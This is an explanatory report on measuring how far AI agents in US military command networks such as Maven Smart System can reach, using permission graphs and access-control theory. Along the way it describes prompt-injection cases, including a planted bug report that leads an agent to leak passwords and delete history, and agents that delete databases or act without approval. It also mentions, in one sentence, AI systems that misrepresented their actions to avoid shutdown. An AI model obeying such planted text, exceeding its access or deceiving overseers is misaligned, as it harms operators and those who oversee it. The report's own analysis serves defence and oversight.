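# Measuring How Far an AI Component Can Reach in an Integrated Military Command Network

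## What an AI component in a command network is, and what its blast radius means

A military command network is the people, software and communication links through which commanders learn what is happening and tell their forces what to do. The US armed forces have spent several years connecting the separate parts of their network through shared software and placing AI models inside it. A model's blast radius, a term from computer security, is everything that a single failure, compromise or misdirected action of the model can affect before something stops it.

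### Command and control, and the software that joins it up

Command, in US doctrine, is a commander's lawful authority to give missions to subordinates. Control is the commander's direction of those forces. Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference* describes it as a form of communication that conveys decisions and intent. The official definition of command and control, reprinted in NIST's *Command and Control*, also includes the personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures that a commander uses to plan and direct an operation. Command and control therefore includes both a staff officer reading an order over the radio and the planning software on that officer's desk.

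According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), each military service developed its own tactical network, and Army networks could not interface with those of the Navy or the Air Force. A system built for one organisation and unable to exchange data with others is usually called a stovepipe.

The Pentagon's remedy, which it has pursued since 2019, is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Joint" means across the services, "all-domain" means across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and "combined" means together with allies. The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) stresses that CJADC2 is a concept and not a system. A Congressional Research Service primer explained an earlier version with the Pentagon's own comparison to Uber, which uses an algorithm to match riders on one app with drivers on another. In the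 military version, sensors supply the targets, and algorithms pick the weapons best placed to engage them. The same primer notes that commanders have traditionally held authority domain by domain, so it is unclear who decides when the network crosses all of them. That uncertainty bears on any AI placed in the middle of the network.

An integration layer, meaning software that connects many separate command systems and shows or moves their data in one place, makes the concept concrete. Without one, analysts do what GAO calls "swivel chair" work, reading information from one system and typing it into another by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, estimated that staff spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. An integration layer removes most of that labour. It also removes an unintended check, because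 the person who retyped each item at least saw it.

### Maven Smart System

The best-documented integration layer in use is Maven Smart System (MSS). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, gives the fullest public description. MSS is a software platform that came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to combat units. Google was an early partner in the project but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analytics company, became the main contractor. MSS is used by all the US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct forces after the services have trained and equipped them.

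MSS shows its users a map. The version that US Central Command ran in 2024 drew on 179 distinct data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. Several kinds of AI process that data. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video for possible targets and mark them with yellow boxes, and people then validate the labels. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike a given target, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same interface and watch the result through the sensor feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this sequence used to run through eight or nine systems, where "humans were literally moving detections left and right".

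Language models add further functions. Maven Threads lets users ask questions about documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants equipped with an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people who do not write code build, test and release functions that run on a language model. Another feature, for sharing intelligence with allies, keeps a policy library run by a language model and automatically sends releasable products to partner networks. This feature deserves attention because its output leaves the US network.

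These functions use one another's output. In a March 2026 demonstration, Palantir loaded detections from drone sensors into MSS, where an AI agent read them and recommended next steps. An agent here is an AI program that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools and other software. An AI component is any model or agent built into command software, with accounts, tools and data feeds of its own or borrowed from a user. The vision model that draws yellow boxes and an assistant made in Agent Studio are both AI components. MSS is the platform that holds them.

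The platform is also spreading beyond targeting. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), Stanley counted "six, eight, ten" older systems that MSS had already replaced, and described work to add force readiness, supply chains and budget data. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that it had more than 100,000 users by September 2026. Each added function brings an AI component closer to systems that have nothing to do with choosing targets. A corrupted logistics table is less alarming than a corrupted target list, but either can cause a campaign to fail.

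### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, announced a project built around AI agents. According to its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The project builds on software from Palantir and Lumbra, whose product coordinates several AI agents.

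The Department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Perez, who covered the launch for the trade publication MeriTalk, described human-supervised agents that recommend courses of action and speed up tasks that now require manual coordination across systems and teams. Officials told her the agents will be available through a common network, so units won't each have to build their own tools. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

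The stated limit covers only the last step in that sequence. It leaves open which intelligence and operational systems the agents scan, since the Department names none, and whether the agents can change records in those systems or only read them. It also leaves open how much an agent's options shape a commander's choice. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. A promise about who fires a weapon does not resolve those concerns, because an agent can do a good deal of damage without firing one.

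### What blast radius means

Security engineers borrowed the phrase "blast radius" from explosives. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding the Blast Radius*, written for people who investigate break-ins to cloud systems, uses it to mean every asset, identity, dataset and downstream service that an attacker can reach from a single point of compromise. The idea underlies "zero trust", a security strategy in which defenders assume that an intruder is already inside. Microsoft sums up the resulting advice as "Minimize blast radius and segment access". For user accounts, this means least privilege, or giving each account only the access its work requires. Microsoft notes that this limits the potential damage if someone steals the account.

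Engineers who work with AI agents have adopted the term with little change. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, defines blast radius as everything that a single error or break-in can touch or change until the agent needs fresh permission to go further. That set depends on the agent's credentials, network routes and tools, and on any other services that will act on its behalf, but not on its instructions. Her example is an incident from spring 2026 in which, by the operator's own account, an agent deleted a company's production database in nine seconds. The backups were lost too, because the same credentials opened both, although the operator had thought of them as separate. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in language-model agents, likewise uses blast radius for the spread of an action's effects through interdependent systems.

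Jarmak's definition ends the blast radius at the next authorisation, which understates how far an error can reach in a command network. Suppose a vision model labels a civilian lorry as a missile launcher, and an officer looking at the same label on the same map approves the strike. The error has then passed through an authorisation. A better boundary is the point where a person, a software rule or a missing connection stops the effect. The radius therefore depends on time as well as connections. CSIS reports that MSS helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. At that pace, a fault that goes unnoticed for an hour could affect over forty strikes.

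Blast radius measures the consequences of a component's failure, regardless of how often it fails. Jarmak cites an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues planted hazards in 328 tasks, each set in an agent's workspace (the files and software it works with), and ran every task with 20 combinations of model and surrounding software. Unsafe behaviour appeared in 68 percent of the 6,560 runs. That figure measures how often agents failed under conditions designed to provoke failure. A vision model that errs once in ten thousand images, and whose labels go to every targeting screen in a theatre, has a far larger blast radius than an agent that misbehaves in two runs out of three but can harm only a sealed test folder.

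Blast radius also differs from attack surface, which is the set of ways in. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warn that every tool, data source and memory store attached to an agent gives an attacker another place to plant something. Lawrence's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) describes agents meant to watch the Army's network sensors and take defensive action automatically. It quotes an Army official who worries that if adversaries attack the agents, "now we're exposed". That exposure depends on both the attack surface and the blast radius. An assistant that reads hundreds of feeds but can only write text to one analyst's screen has a large attack surface and a small direct reach. An agent that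 reads a single log but can cut off connections across the whole network has a small attack surface and a large reach. Defenders need to know both, since shrinking one does not automatically shrink the other.

How far an AI component can reach is separate from how skilled its model is. The language model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, but whether that tendency becomes harm depends on the tools available to the agent, according to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 such tools. Anthropic's Claude powered the language functions of MSS, including during the war in Iran. After a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms in 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges vendors to remove Claude from products used in their Pentagon work, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to move away from it. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX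 have since agreed to supply technology for classified networks. Putting a different model behind an assistant may make it cleverer or better behaved, but the new model would have the same accounts, feeds and controls.

An AI's skill affects how much of its reach it can use, since a capable model may find an indirect path to a system that a weaker one would miss. That is a reason to measure what the access permits rather than what the current model has managed to reach, particularly when models change every few months and their permissions may stay the same for years.

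### One set of access, several causes of failure

Discussion of military AI centres on three kinds of failure. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. A compromised one acts for an attacker, who may have stolen its credentials or hidden instructions in a document it reads. A mistaken one gets something wrong. People who worry about one of these are often sceptical of the others, but their disagreement is largely irrelevant to blast radius, because all three failures start from the same accounts and connections. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies cover all three in a single document and state that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

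Their own scenarios show the overlap. In one, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and approves payments. In another, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because nothing in its permissions prevents it. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a real case that involved no attacker. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal.

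The cause does matter for the part of the definition about what stops the failure. A mistake isn't aimed at anything, and nobody is hiding it. An attacker looks for the most damaging target within reach, and the audit logs appear legitimate because the actions run under a trusted identity, which delays detection. The agencies also note that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid being shut down. A careful estimate should therefore assume the same reach in every case, but a longer time to detection when an attacker or the AI is concealing its actions.

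The six agencies' general advice on agents is to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. One of the six is the US National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon. The guidance appeared in May 2026, and the Department of War launched Agent Network the following month. Military planners may have good reasons to accept more risk than a procurement office would. To weigh that risk, they would need to know how much an agent in a command network can reach, and no public analysis fully answers that question.

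### Measured reach and claimed reach

Two questions follow. The first is how to measure the reach of an AI component: which systems it can get to, what it may do in each, whose orders it can shape, and how far one failure could spread before something stops it. Most of the tools come from computer security, which developed them for databases and user accounts, not for orders to an artillery battery.

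The second is whether the real reach is smaller than official statements suggest. Stanley speaks of a "golden thread" of data running from sensors to decisions and action, but GAO found in April 2025 that the services were still pursuing their command projects largely in isolation. An AI cannot directly alter a system that its platform does not touch, so the gaps in the network may limit these components more than any designed safeguard does. How well that limit holds depends on the staff, who still carry information by hand between systems that software has not yet joined.

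## Counting the systems an AI can reach

Any measure of an AI component's blast radius begins with finding which systems it can affect. These may include systems it has no account on, because a system it can log in to may pass data to others, and people may act on what the AI tells them. The standard method in computer security for tracing such chains is to draw the network as a graph, a set of points connected by arrows, and follow the arrows outward from the point of concern.

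### Drawing the graph and following it

Systems, user accounts, agents and people all appear as points. A "can log in to" arrow runs from an agent to each account it holds, and from the account to every system it opens. A "can send to" arrow runs from one system to another that automatically takes in its data. A "can act through" arrow runs from an agent to a person or another agent that will use their own authority to act on the first agent's requests or advice. The arrows are one-way. If a drone-video system sends still pictures to an archive, the arrow runs from the video system to the archive, and nothing that happens in the archive can alter the video.

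An arrow requires both a network route and a permission. An agent with only a route gets as far as a login page, while an agent with only a permission holds a valid password for a system that its server cannot contact. For a "can send to" arrow, the route is the data link, and the permission is a setting that makes the receiving system accept whatever arrives. Where the arrow leads through an officer, the route is that the officer can see the agent's output, and the permission is the officer's authority to enter it into another system.

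The analyst starts with a set that contains only the agent, adds every point that an arrow from inside the set leads to, and repeats this until a round adds nothing new. In symbols, R₀ contains only the agent, and Rₖ₊₁ is Rₖ plus every point y for which some x in Rₖ has an arrow x → y. The process always ends because the network has a finite number of points and every round except the last adds at least one. The final set is the reachable set. The analyst counts only the systems in it, because accounts and people matter here as ways of getting to systems.

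### A headquarters with twelve systems

Consider an invented headquarters with 12 command systems and one AI planning agent. Its programme documents describe all 12 systems as connected.

| System | How the agent gets there | Which counts include it |
|---|---|---|
| Track picture (the live map of forces) | Own account | Stated, granted, effective |
| Imagery archive | Own account | Stated, granted, effective |
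| Weather | Own account | Stated, granted, effective |
| Logistics | Own account | Stated, granted, effective |
| Air tasking planner | Own account | Stated, granted, effective |
| Personnel | The logistics login also opens it | Stated, effective |
| Artillery fires | The air tasking planner sends it updates automatically | Stated, effective |
| Partner portal | A second agent posts material there for allies | Stated, effective |
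| Air defence | Officers retype the agent's advice into it | Stated; effective if links through people count |
| Drone video | No way in: it sends stills to the archive and accepts nothing back | Stated |
| Submarine operations | No way in: the interface exists only as a plan | Stated |
| Special-programme planning | No way in: it runs on a separate network with no route | Stated |

In the first round, arrows lead from the agent to its five accounts, to the second agent and to the officers who read its advice. The second round adds the systems these give access to: the five on which the agent has accounts, plus personnel, the partner portal and air defence. The third round adds artillery fires, through the planner's automatic updates. A fourth round adds nothing, so the reachable set contains nine systems, or eight if the analyst leaves the officers out.

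The example gives three measures of reach. Stated reach is the number of systems that programme documents or officials describe as connected, here 12. Granted reach is the number of systems on which someone has directly given the AI an account or permission, here 5. Effective reach is the number of systems the AI can affect through any chain of accounts, interfaces, other agents or people, here 8 or 9.

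Stated reach usually describes a platform, not any one AI inside it. For example, CSIS counted 179 data sources in Central Command's version of Maven Smart System, a figure that measures how much flows into the platform but not what an assistant built there could change. Granted reach is the easiest number to obtain, since an administrator can read it off a list of accounts, but in this headquarters it omits at least three systems the agent can reach. It can also be too high. If an administrator gave the agent an account on special-programme planning, granted reach would rise to 6, but effective reach would not change because no route leads there.

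The arrows are harder to collect than the accounts. Jarmak warns that an inventory of the tools named in an agent's instructions will miss authority the agent gets from its surroundings, such as credentials stored where it works. The personnel system is an example, since nobody decided that a planning agent should see personnel records.

Following arrows also assumes that the agent can influence what each system along the way sends out. The artillery fires system belongs in the set only if the agent's account on the planner lets it influence what the planner sends out. If the account is read-only, the agent's reach along that path ends at the planner. A plain count is therefore an upper limit, given the arrows on the drawing, until the analyst adds the agent's permissions in each system.

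### Whether access can spread

The count of eight or nine applies to a network whose permissions stay fixed, but permissions change as administrators create accounts, users share files, and programs pass on rights they hold. In the 1970s, computer scientists asked whether anyone could predict where such changes might lead.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gives the question a mathematical form. It describes a computer system as a table with a row for each active party (a user or a running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists that party's rights over that object. A fixed list of commands can change the table. In one example, Sam creates a file called Data and gives Joe the right to read it. The starting table is safe for a particular right if no sequence of commands could add that right to a cell that lacked it.

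They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every protection system. The proof builds a table that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that writes symbols on a tape. Each party in the table stands for one square of the tape, and its rights record the symbol written there. A certain right then leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict that for every machine, so no algorithm can decide for every table whether a right can leak.

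Harrison and his colleagues noted that an analyst may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. If nobody can create new parties or objects, an algorithm can always decide whether a system is safe, though it may take impractically long. They also found a method for systems in which each command makes only a single change, but thought such systems too simple to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the paper, one in its treatment of those simple systems and one in the way it converts one version of the safety question into another, but the main theorem still holds.

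For a command network, the theorem means that counting what an agent can reach today is easy, even with thousands of points, but guaranteeing a limit on what it could reach later is hard if people and software can freely create accounts, tools and permissions. Maven Smart System lets staff build and release new functions, so its graph can change whenever they do.

One response was to restrict how rights can move. The take-grant model allows only four operations. A party with the "take" right over another can copy the other's rights, and a party with the "grant" right over another can share its own rights with the other. Any party can also create new objects or remove its own rights. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) showed that this restriction makes the question tractable. *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection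 System* (Bishop, 1988) explains that the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the starting graph, even when parties can create unlimited new objects.

The shared login in the headquarters is a take, because once the agent can use the logistics login, it acquires whatever else that login opens, including the personnel system. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, refined the model by working out when a party can obtain a right that no original holder hands over, which he called theft. He also found the smallest number of parties who must act for a right to travel from one place to another.

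*Extending The Take-Grant Protection System* (Frank and Bishop, 1996) turned the take-grant model into something close to a reach calculation. Its procedure applies every rule until no rule adds anything, which produces the most permissive graph that the starting one allows. In the worst case, the work grows with the fourth power of the number of points, so a thousand points could need a trillion operations, which is heavy but feasible today. Frank and Bishop also assign an amount of effort to each step along a route, so that a standard shortest-path method can find the route that takes the least effort, which helps defenders who cannot watch every link.

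The take-grant model cannot represent software flaws, and its four rules are simpler than the access rules of a real headquarters. Its results can be no more accurate than the translation of those access rules into the model.

### Attack graphs and identity graphs

Attack graphs account for intruders who don't need permission because they can find a faulty program. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) defines an attack graph as a compact representation of every path through a system that ends with the intruder achieving a goal. An arrow still requires a route, but a known flaw can take the place of a permission.

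A flaw would affect the three systems outside the agent's reach differently. It cannot help an attacker reach submarine operations or special-programme planning, because no route leads to either. Drone video is less secure. If only software keeps its link to the archive one-way, a single flaw might let traffic flow back along it.

Professional attack testers used to draw these graphs by hand, which *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* calls impractical for graphs of more than a hundred nodes. The paper instead uses model checking, which automatically explores every state a system can enter. Because the number of states grows exponentially, *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, by Ou, Boyer and McQueen, replaces them with a graph of individual facts, such as "the attacker controls this server", and this graph grows far more slowly. Such methods usually assume that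 an intruder never loses access once gained. This makes large networks manageable, but may slightly overstate reach where two kinds of access cannot coexist. Every version needs a list of known flaws, so none accounts for undiscovered ones.

Military networks pose a related problem, because authorities often approve systems one at a time. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time (2000)* studies whether an opponent could use the connections between individually approved systems to move data improperly, without defeating any single system strong enough to be trusted with that data flow. Its algorithm determines this from the list of computers, links and data classes. Approving each of the headquarters' 12 systems separately would not show whether an opponent could do this.

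Identity graphs concentrate on accounts and who can use them. BloodHound, made by the security company SpecterOps, is a widely used example. In July 2026 the company extended it to AI agents built with Microsoft's tools. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, explains that the extension addresses the risk that an agent may use the authority of someone other than the person calling on it. For example, a junior employee may be allowed to use an assistant that connects to company data with the login of the colleague who built it. The employee can then obtain data through the assistant that their own account could not open. Each setting looks reasonable alone, so a review that checked them one at a time would approve them all.

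BloodHound uses an "acts as" arrow to show which login an AI agent uses. It also follows agents that start automated workflows, which can start further workflows under other people's logins, until the original user's permissions no longer affect the decision. Shamir's article promotes a commercial product but describes some of its gaps. The software draws an "acts as" arrow only after confirming the agent's login, and it omits several other relationships, including some shared connections, because SpecterOps cannot yet collect them reliably.

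That caution produces a lower limit, whereas attack graphs make worst-case assumptions that raise their counts. A headquarters that ran only BloodHound would probably find the shared personnel login but miss the officers who retype advice into air defence, because no account setting records what they do. An assessor could draw confirmed and suspected arrows in different colours on the same diagram, then count the reachable systems once using only the confirmed arrows and once using both.

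### Definitions written for AI agents

An AI agent's behaviour is hard to predict because it decides its next step while it is running. The survey *SoK* proves that no program can decide in advance whether an arbitrary agent will stay within a set of permitted actions. The proof considers an agent instructed to simulate a program and delete a protected directory if that program ever finishes. Predicting whether the agent will delete the directory would require predicting whether the program finishes, which is impossible in general. Reach calculations avoid this problem because they measure what an agent could do, not what it will choose to do. The survey cites graph methods that define an action's scope this way, as every resource that a party can access in a graph of permissions.

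Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, argue that attack graphs describe fixed configurations and do not handle agents whose sequence of calls is set only at run time. They instead draw a graph of tools, with an arrow from one tool to another if the first tool's output is the right type of data for an input the second requires, or if test runs show that values from the first tool's output, such as a password, often reappear in the second's input. They then pick the entry point that is best for an attacker, follow the arrows, and report the share of high-risk tools within reach. Across 160 tools in three test collections, their method for trimming permissions cut that share from 100 percent to 15.9 percent, and agents still completed 78.2 percent of their tasks. The completion rate is out of date because the models dated from 2024, but the arrows depend mostly on the tools.

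Their rule about data types has an awkward consequence for command networks. The weather system in the example has no interface to the air tasking planner, but an agent with accounts on both can copy a forecast from one to the other. Giving the agent the second account therefore creates a connection that no network diagram shows. Giving one agent accounts on five unconnected systems would link all of them.

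*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI (2026)* measures reach by the variety of an agent's actions. It defines the direct radius as the greatest distance between any two actions the agent can take itself, and the effective radius as the greatest distance when actions it can bring about through others are included. For one agent in the paper's worked example, the direct radius is about 0.055 and the effective radius is about 0.219, about four times as large. This gap corresponds to the difference between granted and effective reach, though a distance between actions is harder to explain to a commander than a number of systems.

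Agents also hand work to one another, and the central question is whose permissions then apply. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems (2026)* finds fault with two simple answers. If every agent inherits the full authority of the person who started the task, each has more access than it needs. If every agent uses only its own account, the chain may be unable to finish the work. Separate accounts also allow what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The partner portal in the example is vulnerable to this because the planning agent cannot post there but can ask an agent that can.

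A popular remedy is to narrow permissions at every handover. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents (2026)* gives the example that an agent asked to summarise something should not inherit the right to change files. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) defines an agent's maximal blast radius as the resources it has permission to use, except any whose damage rating exceeds what remains of a damage budget. He proves that the blast radius can never grow from one agent to the next if each agent receives only the permissions that both the previous agent and its own role have, and the budget already spent carries over.

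The theorem requires software outside the AI model to work out that overlap. If the headquarters adopted the rule, the second agent would lose access to the partner portal whenever it worked on the planning agent's behalf, and effective reach without the officers would fall from 8 to 7. The agents would also get less work done. In Muruaga's tests, his full set of controls reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points. The theorem's guarantee does not cover two agents that keep their own accounts and only exchange messages, as in the example.

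*VERA (2026)*, which deals with withdrawing delegated authority, calculates what a cut would achieve by subtracting everything still reachable after certain links are removed from everything reachable in the full graph. Cutting the shared login would put the personnel system out of the agent's reach. If the second agent also had a personnel account, the cut would achieve nothing, because that path would remain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents (2026)*, a survey, notes that VERA deliberately preserves access as long as one independent path of authority is still valid. That suits a system that must keep running, but an officer trying to contain a faulty agent needs to find every path.

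### People who pass things on, and systems that only read

A human-carried link exists only because a person copies one system's output into another system or acts on it there. Whether to count such a link is the most disputable choice in the calculation. In the example, counting it gives nine systems instead of eight.

One reason not to count links that run through people is that a person can refuse to pass information on. If every conversation made an arrow, a single lunch between one of the agent's readers and someone from the submarine staff would raise the count from nine to ten. A few more such conversations could bring in every system and make the measure useless. But people often do not refuse, so there is also a case for counting these links. Officers who spend a shift moving data between screens, the "swivel chair" work that GAO described, have little time to question each item.

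In their 1976 work on safety, Harrison and colleagues advised analysts to delete "reliable" parties from the table before testing it, meaning those who could pass on a right but whom the owner trusts not to. Deleting trustworthy officers makes sense for an attack that needs an officer's deliberate help, but not for a mistake. An honest officer who believes a false air track will type it into the air defence system, and may do so more promptly out of conscientiousness.

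A reasonable test is whether the copying is routine and whether the person has the time and an independent source to check what they copy. In the example, officers routinely retype the agent's advice, so air defence counts. A commander who hears a forecast in a briefing, weighs it against other reports and then telephones the submarine staff does not create a link. Where the answer is uncertain, an assessor can report both figures and the number of people who would have to pass the error on. Snyder calculated a similar number for conspirators. A chain through three officers is less concerning than one through a single clerk, provided that the three do not all rely on the same screen.

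It is similarly unclear whether to count a system that only reads the AI's output. The agent has no account on the artillery fires system and cannot log in to it, but that system takes in updates from the planner. Bishop's distinction between the transfer of rights and the transfer of information is useful here. In his example, a user is shown a document they have no authority to read, so information moves although no permission changes. He adds rules for tracing such flows and assumes that any information that could flow has done so.

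A system that reads the AI's output counts as within reach only if it does something different as a result, since counting every reader would be too broad here. The artillery fires system counts because it would change where guns may shoot if the planner reported aircraft in an area. A backup server that stores the same report does not count until someone restores data from it, because nobody consults it before acting.

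An assessor who cares about secrecy needs a second count, of the systems whose data flows to the agent. A false record spreads from the agent to the systems that read its output, but a leak begins in the systems that the agent reads. For example, drone video is outside the agent's effective reach, but the agent can open the imagery archive, which holds stills from that video. It could pass the stills to the second agent, which could post them for allies to see. Drone video therefore belongs in the second count.

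Removing the agent's archive account would close that path, but the agent may need the archive for its work. Muruaga instead tested software outside the model that blocks dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending something outside. He assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. In the four settings he tried, between 75 and 100 percent of attempts to send data out succeeded without his controls, and none succeeded with them. However, his software tracks actions only within a single session, so an attacker who reads the pictures in one session and posts them in another would get past it.

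## Counting what the AI may do: read, write, recommend and task

The planning agent in the example reaches nine systems, if the count includes air defence, and the count weights them all equally. But someone who stole the agent's weather login would learn only a forecast, while someone who stole its login to the air tasking planner could try to send aircraft to the wrong place. An analyst therefore needs to record which systems the agent can reach and what it may do in each.

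### Four rights

An agent can read a system if it can obtain the data there. It can write if it can add, change or delete records that other people or programs use. It can recommend if it can present an option or assessment to someone with the authority to act on it. It can task if it can cause a unit, sensor or weapon to receive an order, either directly or after someone approves. An agent may hold several of these rights in the same system.

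Whether an agent is recommending or tasking depends on who writes the order. If an officer reads the agent's advice and then writes an order, the agent has recommended. If the agent drafts the order and the software sends it as soon as the officer clicks "approve", the agent has a tasking right with an approval gate, meaning that a person must consent before the action takes effect. The distinction matters because an officer has to think about each part of an order to write it, but may approve a drafted one without reading it.

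A power to interrupt is weaker than a gate, because the action goes ahead if nobody reacts. Specialists call an arrangement with a gate "human in the loop" and one with only a power to interrupt "human on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a drone that can work either way, the Altius made by the defence company Anduril. Anduril markets it with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still decide whether to engage each target. The drone could complete the mission without that decision, so the gate is there by choice. The analyst should note whether software enforces a gate or only a procedure does, since a commander under pressure can waive a procedure.

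The analyst also records whether people can reverse the action and its effects. Restoring a deleted fuel record from a backup does not bring back a convoy that set out because of the error. Finally, the analyst notes how long the action takes to have an effect, compared with how long people take to notice it. Staff have days to catch a false entry that changes next week's supply plan, but they may have only seconds to catch one on a live map.

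### The headquarters, right by right

Suppose the headquarters has set up its planning agent as follows. "None" means that the agent can act without anyone's consent.

| System | Right | Approval gate | Reversible? | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Read | None | A leaked forecast soon goes out of date | Seconds |
| Imagery archive | Read | None | Not if images leak | Seconds |
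| Personnel | Read | None | Not if records leak | Seconds |
| Track picture | Read, write | None | The map is, but actions based on it may not be | Seconds |
| Logistics | Read, write | None | Until supplies move | Hours |
| Partner portal | Write, through the second agent | None | Not once allies have read the post | Minutes |
| Air tasking planner | Read, task | One officer approves the air plan | Until aircraft release weapons | Hours |
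| Artillery fires | Task | The same officer's approval | The order is, but a missed chance to fire is not | Seconds after approval |
| Air defence | Recommend | An officer decides whether to retype the advice | Until a missile launches | Minutes |

The agent can read six systems and write to three. It can cause orders to go out on two systems after one approval, and it influences a third through officers who retype its advice. It cannot issue any order without approval.

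Both tasking rights depend on the same click, the officer's approval of the agent's draft air plan. Once the plan is approved, the planner sends the aircraft routes to the artillery fires system, which orders the guns not to fire through that airspace. Nobody on the artillery staff has to agree to this order. The officer, who is checking an air plan, may not think about the guns.

Reading is usually the least dangerous right, but it can give an attacker a way to use the others. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to summarise bug reports. One report contains hidden instructions, and the agent obeys them by sending the developer's passwords to an outsider and deleting the project's history. In the headquarters, a document planted in the imagery archive could similarly cause the AI to leak or delete the track picture. The paper also warns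 that individually harmless actions can combine into a harmful chain, so an analyst should look for dangerous combinations of rights as well as dangerous rows.

Keeping such a table up to date is manageable for one agent, but Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that the Pentagon's general AI portal had deployed more than 60,000. A defence intelligence official outside the Agent Network programme told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

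### Why write access can matter more than a tasking right

If the planning agent drafts a plan that sends two aircraft to the wrong valley, an officer sees the plan and may reject it. If the officer approves it, the error affects those aircraft, the people in the valley and the guns along the route.

In the other failure, the agent marks a friendly transport plane as hostile on the track picture. The air defence crew see a hostile aircraft, the officer planning air missions sends fighters towards it, and a supply officer holds back a convoy. The agent also uses its own false entry when it drafts the next plan. Everyone who approves an order has checked it against the same false picture. An approval gate only catches orders that look wrong to the approver, so a component that can change what the approver sees can get a bad order approved without drafting it. Deleting a real track would be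 just as harmful and harder to notice.

How far such an error spreads depends on how many people rely on the same map. CSIS reports that Palantir's documentation describes Maven Smart System (MSS) screens as sharing "a live, synchronized view" of the battlespace. Stanley told the subcommittee that MSS serves decision-makers from forward-deployed operators up to the President, and that the European Command is turning it into a replacement for its older common map. He also described the War Data Platform, a separate Pentagon data store, as the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. That platform now exchanges data in both directions with logistics and personnel databases, so an error in it could travel back into them.

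False supply records can distort plans too. Planners at US Central Command used to combine operational and logistics information by hand in documents and slides. After the Pentagon joined two large data systems, according to GAO, they could see at once whether a plan would run into supply problems. A false fuel level could now make a sound plan look impossible without anyone issuing a wrong order. Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that the war in Iran had shown a need to plan against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, Defense One reported, so planners' dependence on supply data is likely to grow.

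None of these accounts establishes that an AI component may write to the shared records without a person's consent. A shared map also lets thousands of people see a false track, and one of them may know better and get it corrected for everyone. Separate maps have a different advantage, since a disagreement between two of them would be a warning. Much depends on whether each track is labeled with its source. An officer who can see that only an AI has reported an aircraft can ask for confirmation from a second sensor before acting.

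### What the Agent Network assurance covers

The planning agent in the example would also meet the Department of War's assurance that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", because the agent cannot issue an order without approval. It could still put a false aircraft on everyone's map.

The assurance is worded much like the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The MSS strike workflow, which runs on software from Palantir, one of the two companies behind Agent Network, clarifies what selecting a target means.

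In that workflow, the vision model writes when it marks possible targets, although people review its labels, and the algorithm recommends when it ranks aircraft for the strike. The user picks a target, compares the options and gives the order in one interface.

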